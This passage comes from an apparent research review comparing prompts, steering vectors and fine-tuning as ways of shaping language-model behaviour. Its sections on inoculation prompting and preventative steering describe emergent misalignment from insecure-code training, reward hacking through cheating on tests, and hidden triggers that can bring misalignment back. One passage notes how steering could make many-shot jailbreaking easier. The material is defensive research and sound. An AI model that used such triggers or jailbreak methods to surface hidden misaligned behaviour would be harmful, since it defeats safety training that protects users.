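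The vectors also failed to reproduce part of what the models had learned. After fine-tuning on insecure code, Qwen 3.5 27B often put unnecessary code into its harmful answers. A judge scored this tendency at 40.3 out of 100 for the fine-tuned model and 11.4 for the steered one. This narrow habit apparently depended more on the weights, or on steering beyond the first few tokens.

A single direction did not produce the whole effect in these experiments. When the team restricted the steering to a small number of directions, harmful answers increased rapidly over the first few and levelled off at about ten. This is consistent with the rank-1 result, because training can find one effective direction even if an ordinary update spreads the effect over several.

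### Supplying a trait during training

The experiments described so far remove a weight update and test whether a vector can replace it. Other experiments supply a vector or prompt during training and test whether the weights then learn less.

Suppose fitting the fine-tuning data requires a shift of 4 units toward some trait, such as flattery. Ordinary training puts all 4 into the weights. If the experimenter adds a vector that provides 3 during training, the weights need to learn only 1. When the experimenter then removes the vector, the model flatters much less than it would have after ordinary training. If the vector provided 6, the weights would learn −2, and without the vector the model would flatter less than it did before training.

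If this works, the vector and the weight change are substitutes in the sense that gradient descent pushes the weights less toward a trait when the vector already supplies it. The two don't have to match on every input or work the same way inside the model.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the vector version, preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or hallucination. The experimenter adds this vector to the residual stream during fine-tuning and removes it before the model is used. Chen and Arditi later recommended the method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

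Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested it on three models, with data designed to teach sycophancy or hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning raised trait levels from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the levels after training with the vector at the highest strength tested.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
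| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The vector clearly replaced much of the learned sycophancy in Llama, but in most cases fine-tuning still trained most of the trait into the weights. By contrast, the hallucination vector greatly reduced compliance with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the hallucination data, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 72.3% of a set of these requests, and preventative steering with the vector reduced this to 4.4%. Most of the reduction came at steering strengths where the model still hallucinated in over 96% of cases.

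A vector named after one trait can therefore replace a different part of what the weights would have learned. The data taught the models to hallucinate and also weakened their refusals, and the vector may have supplied the weakened refusals better than the hallucination. Sycophancy vectors had smaller and less consistent effects on safety. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they chose the layers for the largest model by scaling up their choices for a smaller one.

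### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two teams published a version that uses prompts, called inoculation prompting. It adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training data, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to write in capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish without capitals.

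The method also reduced emergent misalignment. The team trained the model on insecure code while telling it that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". It still learned to write insecure code but was much less likely to behave badly elsewhere. The same sentence worked with two other datasets, including one that contained only unpopular tastes in art and music.

*Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four unwanted behaviours: cheating on programming tests, agreeing with users' wrong answers, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews and writing abusive replies. The method reduced all four while largely preserving the skills the data were meant to teach. A model trained entirely on cheating solutions could write correct programs more often than before training. It could still learn from those examples how to write valid code and follow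 instructions.

Later work reports that inoculation prompting works in larger systems too. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it cut emergent misalignment from cheating by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

Several findings support the substitution account. The content of the prompt matters, so not every difference between training and test prompts is enough. Tan and colleagues tried a prompt worded almost the same as a successful one but with no mention of flawed code, and it did not prevent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse than requests to cheat.

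Prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training also tend to be better at keeping the model from learning it during training. Wichers and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four settings. We would expect this if training changed the weights only to add what the prompt did not supply.

Tan and colleagues manipulated the link directly by first teaching a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." Using this sentence as the inoculation prompt then worked about as well as an explicit instruction at reducing how much Spanish the model learned. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

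### A hidden trait instead of a missing one

Inoculation might also work by teaching the model when to show the trait. Every training example contains both the inoculation prompt and the unwanted behaviour, so the model could learn to behave badly only when the prompt is present. It would then behave well without the prompt, though the trait would still be in its weights. Riché and Warncke argued in 2026 that a fixed training prompt can make any trait conditional in this way, including traits that the prompt doesn't describe.

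One result from Wichers and colleagues fits this explanation better than simple substitution. None of their prompts made the base version of Qwen 2 7B cheat before training, yet training with the same prompts reduced how much it learned to cheat. Under simple substitution, a prompt that doesn't elicit cheating should not reduce how much the model learns to cheat. However, the model may have learned to follow instructions early in training, so that the prompts began to elicit cheating later.

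Tests with other prompts provide more direct evidence. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts, including one that only described the security of the model's code, could still bring out the broad misalignment in inoculated models. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when someone explicitly asked for it.

Riché and colleagues looked for such hidden traits systematically, using prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure or shared its key words. After inoculation prompting, even telling a model that it was "not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring out its misalignment. An unwanted trait that returns under such prompts must still be in the weights.

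To reduce this problem, they supplied the unwanted trait through a LoRA update. They trained this update on the trait alone, froze it, and attached it while training a second update on data with both wanted and unwanted traits. They then discarded the frozen update. Because nothing in the text showed that it was attached, no similar prompt should be able to imitate it. In three sets of tests, they found no new prompts that brought out the trait. An automated search for harmful behaviour also found none, which they describe as weak evidence.

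This version also adds evidence for substitution. Attaching the frozen update lowered the training loss from the start, as expected if the update already accounted for part of the data. A random update of the same size had no effect on what the model learned. An update for an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but it also reduced the wanted one, so some of the benefit may come from making what the model learns conditional on the attached update.

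A frozen update can supply behaviour that a prompt cannot. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a cipher, hoping it would learn French but not the cipher. The base model could not write in the cipher however they prompted it. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher during training, but the frozen update largely prevented it.

Across nine experiments, the frozen update suppressed unwanted traits more than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did, but it preserved less of the wanted traits. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Riché and colleagues preserved more of the wanted traits by letting the model learn when to weaken the frozen update, but some of the hidden triggers came back in the version that preserved the most.

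## Measurements of behaviour under prompts, steering and fine-tuning

In the replacement experiments, a vector often reproduced much of the effect of a prompt or a weight update, but the results don't show how much of one method matches a given amount of another. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to convert between examples and steering. Its formula predicts how likely a model is to show a behaviour, given the number of examples in its prompt and the strength of a steering vector.

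### A common scale for examples and steering

The formula treats the model as choosing between a concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, and its complement c′, which covers everything else. After the model reads a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The terms on the right are the prior and the evidence from the prompt. Examples add evidence, as flips did for the coin predictor, and steering shifts the prior.

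If every example added the same amount, the evidence from N examples would be proportional to N. In practice, later examples help less. Earlier studies found that a model's loss on the nth example falls roughly as a power law, L∞ + A/n^α. Bigelow and colleagues in effect count the shrinking part, A/n^α, as the evidence from that example. For α between 0 and 1, the total is approximately

Σₙ A/n^α ≈ A N^(1−α) / (1 − α) = γN^(1−α)

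This discount comes from observed learning curves. Bayes' rule alone would give independent examples equal weight.

For steering, they assume that each concept has its own direction in the activations, nearly perpendicular to the others, and that the log-odds of c rise linearly as the activation moves along c's direction d. Adding md to the activation then raises the log-odds by am, where a is proportional to |d|². The increase is the same whatever the prompt contains, so

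log-odds of c = b + am + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior log-odds without steering. The probability of c is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which reaches 50% when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the tipping point:

N* = [−(b + am) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

As an invented example, suppose the prior log-odds are −4, the evidence equals √N, and a steering vector adds 2.

| Examples in prompt | Log-odds, unsteered | Probability, unsteered | Log-odds, steered | Probability, steered |
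|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

Steering moves the tipping point from 16 examples to 4. Adding the vector has the same effect as adding 4 examples when the prompt has none, 12 when it has 4, and 20 when it has 16. The equivalent number grows because each further example adds less.

The vector's effect on the probability also depends on the starting point. It raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and by 38 with four. A vector that looks weak in an ordinary test could therefore make a model much easier to attack by many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour.

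Calling the steering term a "prior" is partly a matter of interpretation, since a constant added to the log-odds could equally count as extra evidence. The substantive claim is that the effects of steering and of the examples add. If steering instead changed how much the model learned from each example, the learning curve would change in slope as well as position.

### How well the formula predicts behaviour

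Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and a belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The persona would answer yes to half and no to the rest. The prompts contained up to 128 examples of the persona's answers. They made steering vectors by averaging activation differences and added them at the single layer where they worked best.

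The main model was Llama 3.1 8B. For each persona, the team combined 25 prompt lengths with 29 steering strengths, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They fitted the formula's four constants to these 725 averages. The correlation between its predictions for held-out strengths and the model's behaviour averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The mean correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B.

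This is an impressive result for a formula with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. Each round of cross-validation held out two or three neighbouring strengths, so the formula mostly had to interpolate between strengths already in the fit. The fit also included every prompt length. Many of the averages were close to 100%, where any S-shaped curve would do well. Predicting the tipping points was harder, and the correlations for those were 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

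The yes-or-no format also makes it easier for two interventions to look interchangeable. When only two answers are possible, one number describes the model's behaviour completely, so both interventions only have to raise that number. Written answers can differ in many other ways. The team tried a task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news. The correlation was 0.96, but they measured only the probability of the swapped label.

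The formula fails when steering is strong. On Llama 3.1 8B, the expected S-shaped curve held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond a strength that varied by persona, the probability moved towards 50%, even when the prompt was full of examples, whereas the formula predicts that it should approach 0 or 100%. Xu and colleagues saw a similar breakdown when they increased the strength of vectors and weight updates. On Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength Bigelow and colleagues describe.

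In one side experiment, they computed steering vectors from activations recorded after the model had read several examples, and scaled them to the length of the ordinary vector. These vectors had a weaker effect, which is also hard to explain, since one might expect the examples to make the persona's direction clearer.

### Control on the same tasks

Ostermann and colleagues point out that most studies of steering compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, and few include fine-tuning. One exception is *AxBench*, the benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) that Xu and colleagues used to test SPLIT. The model has to work one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for its use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

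The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one weak result lowers it more than it would lower a simple average. A steering method therefore can't score well just by mentioning bridges in every answer. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give zero.

The table shows scores for vectors and adapters. Methods that act on one layer were applied at layer 20. The figures for later methods come from Heyman and Vandeputte. RePS, a training method from Wu, Yu and colleagues, uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. HyperSteer uses a hypernetwork to produce a vector from a description of the concept. LoReFT is a low-rank activation adapter.

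| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | Not tested |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Wu, Arora and colleagues concluded that prompting beat every other method, followed by fine-tuning. But on the smaller model, prompting, LoReFT and full fine-tuning scored almost the same. Prompting's lead came from the larger model, which probably follows instructions better, whereas LoRA's score was no better on the larger model.

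Scores on the benchmark depend on the training recipe as well as the type of intervention. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained a constant vector to make the desired answers more probable, and it scored only 0.001 on the smaller model and 0.024 on the larger. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a constant vector at the same layer for the same purpose, and it scored 0.504 and 0.633. The first result is therefore weak evidence of what a constant vector can do.

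Choosing a better vector can help as much as training one. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. In the original study, these directions scored below averaged vectors. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and name the directions, and scored close to LoRA but still well below prompting on the larger model.

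By 2026, PSR outperformed prompting on both models. Heyman and Vandeputte found that it did better because its answers expressed the concept more strongly. On the smaller model, its answers were also noticeably less relevant to the instructions.

Prompting and steering can also work together. In the same team's tests on format instructions, combining the prompt with PSR at one layer raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B and from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral 7B, although coherence fell by six points on Mistral. We would expect this gain in accuracy from the belief formula, because a vector can supply what the prompt lacks.

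### Damage to other abilities

The method that gives the best control may do worse on other measures. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and the same kind of concepts. It measured control and eleven possible side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals.

No steering method achieved more control than prompting without also causing more damage on average. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 9B, as changes from the unmodified model's scores on the 0-to-2 scales. The other languages were Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Full fine-tuning covered only 15 of the 50 concepts.

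| Method | Control gained, English | Fluency lost, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| PSR, every layer | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Averaged vector | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

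PSR gave the most control and prompting did the least damage, so the choice between them depends on which the user values more. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried a million random weightings of the eleven side effects to check whether their conclusion depended on treating them as equally important. In over 99.8% of these weightings, no method beat prompting on both control and damage. When they put most of the weight on a few side effects, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

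In English, the relevance of LoRA and PSR differed by no more than 0.01 points, but in other languages LoRA lost almost twice as much relevance as PSR. LoRA's control rose from 0.82 in English to 0.99 in the other languages, so the updated model kept inserting the concept while its answers became less relevant to the question.

These benchmarks suit prompting in some ways, because every concept has a short description and the models had already learned to follow instructions. But most steering methods used the best of 14 strengths, and prompting had no such adjustment. The scoring is also noisy. In a small check for *AxBench*, the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.58, and people's scores correlated with each other's at 0.57.

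Prompted instructions are easier to override than trained interventions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested methods for suppressing a concept and found that attacks through the prompt defeated instructions to avoid the concept but not the interventions they had trained.

The damage from steering also depends on the concept. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama 3.3 70B more honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. The same method largely preserved the model's abilities when the target was compassion. When used for honesty, the method was meant to correct only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary, but neutral tokens fell on that side too.

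*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B while steering towards B weakened A.

This asymmetry is a problem for the assumptions behind the belief formula. If each concept's log-odds rise along its own steering direction, steering towards A changes B, and steering towards B changes A, both in proportion to d_A·d_B, so the two effects should have the same sign. When they don't, either the model's response is not linear, or the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the one that best indicates it.

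### Learning the same facts from a prompt or from training

Fine-tuning and prompting can also lead a model to draw different conclusions from the same information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in its prompt or as training data, and tested it on questions that required some inference.

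The largest difference between prompting and fine-tuning was on reversed facts. The training data gave fictional celebrities' names before their descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" followed by the film she directed. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model almost always answered correctly when the facts were in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on them.

The fine-tuned model scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among the four names. It favoured names that had followed a description in training, whatever the question. The low score therefore reflects this bias, which could hide some knowledge of the right answer.

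The gap was smaller on other tests:

- For reversed comparisons between nonsense objects, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting had a weaker but still noticeable advantage.
- For syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting did much better.
- For a large set of connected facts about 110 categories, fine-tuning could answer some reversed questions, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer. Prompting was still better overall.
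- When the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to, and had to infer its other properties, both methods struggled.

For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only about an eighth of the documents because very long prompts confused the model. The documents repeated some facts, but the prompted model still had less material to work with.

The results come mainly from one model, and the team did not test newer models that reason at length before answering. They note that nonsense words may make prompting look worse than it would with realistic names. Their finding also does not establish how the methods compare on ordinary tasks. They cite Mosbach and colleagues (2023), who argued that few-shot fine-tuning and in-context learning are more alike than they seem.

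However, weights can store the missing inferences. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences. When they added these to the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model nearly matched prompting on the celebrity test and beat it on many of the other tests. A developer who wants to replace a prompt with a weight update may therefore need to train on what the model infers from the prompt, as context distillation does, not just on the prompt's text.

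## How much a small update can hold, and whether it adds ability

Weights can store facts and the inferences that follow from them, but a small update has limited room. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a language model's mathematics by training 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. A file of B bits can hold at most 2^B different updates, because each bit has two possible values. The base model and the form of the update, such as its rank and precision, therefore fix a list of at most 2^B models before training begins, and training picks one of them.

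For 208 bits, the list has 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², models. A hard prompt of 13 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is likewise one of about 2²⁰³ possible prompts, so in this sense the 13 numbers hold roughly as much as 13 tokens of text.

### From counting to a generalisation bound

A short list makes it harder for training to overfit. Suppose a model has a true error rate e on some kind of problem. Its measured error rate on n independent examples will usually be close to e. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured rate is at least t below e is at most exp(−2nt²).

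This covers a single model chosen in advance. Training chooses a model because it did well on the examples, so the argument has to cover every model that training could have chosen. Adding up the chances for the whole list gives at most

2^B exp(−2nt²)

Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for t gives

t = √((B ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − d, no model on the list has a true error rate more than t above its error rate on the examples.

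GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Morris and colleagues used, has 7,500 training examples. With 208 bits and d = 0.05, t is 0.099, or about 10 percentage points. A model that solved 91% of the training problems should therefore solve at least 81% of new problems of the same kind. For a LoRA update with 3 million 16-bit numbers, t is about 47, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With 7,500 examples, the bound is informative only for updates smaller than about 21,600 bits, or 1,350 such numbers.

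The file size of a LoRA update is only an upper limit on what training stored, and much of the file may be redundant, so a useless bound does not mean that the update has overfitted.

Counting the possible hard prompts also gives a better guarantee than the one Yu and colleagues proved. For ten-token prompts, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the list of possible prompts guarantees the same accuracy with about 5,600 examples instead of 94,000.

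The proof requires the experimenter to fix the code, meaning the rule that turns a file into a model, before seeing the examples. Trying ten codes and keeping the best makes the list of possible models ten times longer, which is equivalent to adding about 3.3 bits to the file. The experimenter can try ten learning rates without adding any bits, because the learning rate affects only which model training picks from the list.

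The examples must also be independent draws from the distribution of interest, and they must not have influenced the base model. If pretraining included the same problems, the list already depends on them and the proof fails. Test problems seen in pretraining would also inflate the score used to check the result. This is a concern for the 13-parameter experiment, because Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

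### Bounds for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the correct one or by running code against tests. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extends the counting argument to this kind of training.

They first had to deal with the randomness of the model's answers. A language model can sample its next token by adding random noise to every token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. With the right noise distribution, this gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The randomness no longer depends on the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as well.

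They also let the penalty depend on the compressed size C of the update that training actually produced. To do this, they divide the permitted failure probability d unevenly, giving updates with shorter codes a larger share. For n problems and k sampled answers per problem, the true accuracy is then below the measured accuracy by at most

(1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/d)) / 2n)

To make C small, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 4B by reinforcement learning with a rank-64 LoRA update, then distilled the result into TinyLoRA, the compact form of update that Morris and colleagues designed. The distilled update had 3,984 trained numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Its compressed size ranged from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for writing database queries.

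The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's. A rank-1 LoRA update of the same base model gave a useless bound, no matter how coarsely the update was rounded.

These results depended on large datasets as well as small updates. The four datasets had between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems. With only 7,500 problems and the same 64 sampled answers per problem, the 7,726-bit update for mathematics would have had a penalty of about 67 points.

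The guarantee covers only new problems from the training distribution. Zhu and colleagues also tested each model on labelled problems from the other three domains. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and domain, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. But this kind of bound only reflects the margin of error of an ordinary test and doesn't depend on the size of the update.

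Zhu and colleagues' main bounds show that the higher scores after training carry over to new problems. They interpret this as evidence that training gave the model new capabilities, but the bounds don't establish that. In the database task, an answer without the required tags got the lowest reward. A model that could already write good queries but left out the tags would also have improved by learning to add them, and that improvement would have generalised.

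### Training 13 parameters

TinyLoRA starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-1 terms ordered by strength. It keeps the r strongest terms, with r = 2 in the main experiments. The columns of V hold their input directions, the columns of U their output directions, and Σ their strengths. The update is

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

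The Pᵢ are fixed random r × r matrices. Training changes only the numbers vᵢ, which many weight matrices can share. In the extreme case, a single number controls the updates to every adapted matrix in the model. Each matrix thus gets an ordinary low-rank update, but from a very small set of possible updates.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct by reinforcement learning on about 8,500 hard mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks.

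| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 recovered 87%.

It is unclear how much the 7B model gained on GSM8K. In their main text, Morris and colleagues say it went from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, a gain of 15 points. But their results table lists 88.2% for the 7B model before training and 76.0% for the 3B model, which makes the 7B model's gain only 3.6 points. The table's baselines come from another paper, so the two starting figures for the 7B model may reflect different test settings, or the main text may give the 3B model's baseline by mistake. The improvement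 on harder benchmarks such as MATH500 is better evidence that such a small update can matter.

Results also depended on the model's size and family. With 16 parameters, the 3B model achieved only about 29% of the average gain from full fine-tuning. Llama models generally needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so other subjects may need larger updates.

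They conjecture that the model may already have the knowledge to solve these problems and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Their larger updates tended to produce longer answers, but they did not test whether length alone explains the gain.

### Why reinforcement learning may need less room

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions, did much worse than reinforcement learning when the updates were very small. Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters gave 91% accuracy on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%. If the untrained model's accuracy was really 88.2%, supervised fine-tuning lowered it in both cases.

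One proposed explanation for the difference is that the model has to learn different things in supervised training and reinforcement learning. Supervised training rewards it for predicting a whole written solution, which includes many arbitrary choices of wording as well as the reasoning that leads to the answer. A tiny update may therefore use its limited capacity on wording. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and learns only which ones were correct. A correct-or-incorrect reward carries at most one bit, so k answers to a problem provide at most k bits.

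This limit can be made precise, because someone who has the base model, the problems and the random seed needs only the rewards to repeat the whole training run. The GSM8K run had 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes, so it involved 90,000 rewards and could have produced at most 2^90,000 different models. This limit holds however many parameters the update has, but it cannot replace the file size in the generalisation bound, because the set of possible models depends on the training problems. It also doesn't explain why as few as 208 bits were enough.

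Another weakness in the comparison between the two methods is that the supervised solutions came from the dataset, so their style may have differed from the model's own, whereas reinforcement learning used text the model generated. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's outputs might give different results.

Zhu and colleagues distilled a teacher into a TinyLoRA update by having the student write the answers and the teacher give feedback on every token. This feedback is much denser than one reward per answer, yet the student's training rewards were about 10% higher than with direct reinforcement learning. Dense feedback therefore doesn't necessarily overload a small update, and text unfamiliar to the student may be the larger problem.

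*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested the capacity of ordinary LoRA updates by comparing ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning in supervised training on two large datasets. High-rank updates learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank updates kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their loss continued to fall, but more slowly.

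Thinking Machines found that even a rank-1 LoRA update matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rather than Qwen, whose pretraining had included data that improved its mathematics. One run had about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, and each answer gave at most one bit of reward, for a total of at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 update had 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that information. The company estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million answers, and predicts that a low-rank LoRA update could reproduce its training.

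Performance depended on which matrices the update changed as well as on the number of parameters. A LoRA update with 0.25 billion parameters in the attention matrices did worse than one with 0.24 billion in the MLP matrices. The number of bits in an update limits how many models training can choose from, but whether a good one is among them depends on which parts of the model the update changes.

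### Measuring what training adds

An update's file size measures how much information it could hold. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much useful information the update gained from the training data.

Before training on each example, the experimenter records the model's loss on the correct answer, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This is the number of bits needed to send the answer to someone who has the same model. The receiver can then train on the answer too, so that both models stay identical. The sum of these losses over all n examples is the cost of sending the whole dataset. If the final model has an average loss of L on new examples, the excess description length (EDL) is

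EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before training on it. If the labels are random, the model has nothing general to learn. Each new label costs about as much to send at the end as at the beginning, and the EDL is close to zero.

Donoway and colleagues use this measure to separate elicitation, which makes an existing ability easy to reach, from teaching, which gives the model an ability it lacks. For example, suppose two models are trained to answer yes-or-no questions, and both start by giving each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. The first can already tell which answers are true, and needs only one example to learn whether to give true answers or false ones. The second has to learn a separate rule for each of four equally common types of question. It learns each rule perfectly from one example, and the training data cycle through the types.

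| Training examples | Elicitation: total EDL | Elicitation: EDL per example | Teaching: total EDL | Teaching: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.5 |

After two examples, the second model has used 2 bits and still has an average loss of 0.5 on new questions, so its EDL is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Its EDL per example rises until it has seen every type of question and then falls, while the first model's falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues propose the rise and fall as a sign of teaching, and the fall from the start as a sign of elicitation. They also expect elicitation to need much less information in total for a similar improvement.

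The signatures are not conclusive. If the second model had only one rule to learn, its figures would be identical to the first model's even though it was learning something new. The pattern depends on how much the model has to learn and how the parts combine, so a small new skill can look like elicitation. Learning an answer format also produces a large early gain, which can hide the pattern for the underlying ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself.

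An experiment they summarise is stronger evidence, because the experimenters had taught the relevant skill themselves and so knew which model had it. Teaching a model multiplication first shifted a later task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

Donoway and colleagues also found that small updates start to fall behind full fine-tuning at an EDL of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. For a LoRA update with 3 million parameters, those thresholds are 30,000 to 300,000 bits for elicitation and over 3 million bits for teaching. The difference is puzzling if the thresholds measure storage, since an update can store the same number of bits for either purpose. They say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is an open question.

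*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports EDL measurements for several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and instruction following. In many cases of elicitation, a few bits from one example were enough to reach a large share of the model's maximum performance. This matters for safety testing because a model that fails a dangerous task may be able to do it after training on one example.

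Donoway also led an earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), which counted trained parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Choosing the parameters more carefully might reduce these numbers, so they are upper limits on how many a task needs.

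### Many attempts at the same problem

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised training, and applying it to reinforcement learning would need further work. Researchers who ask whether reinforcement learning adds ability have mostly used pass@k instead, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model can solve a problem in 256 attempts, training that makes it succeed on the first attempt may only have made an existing solution more likely.

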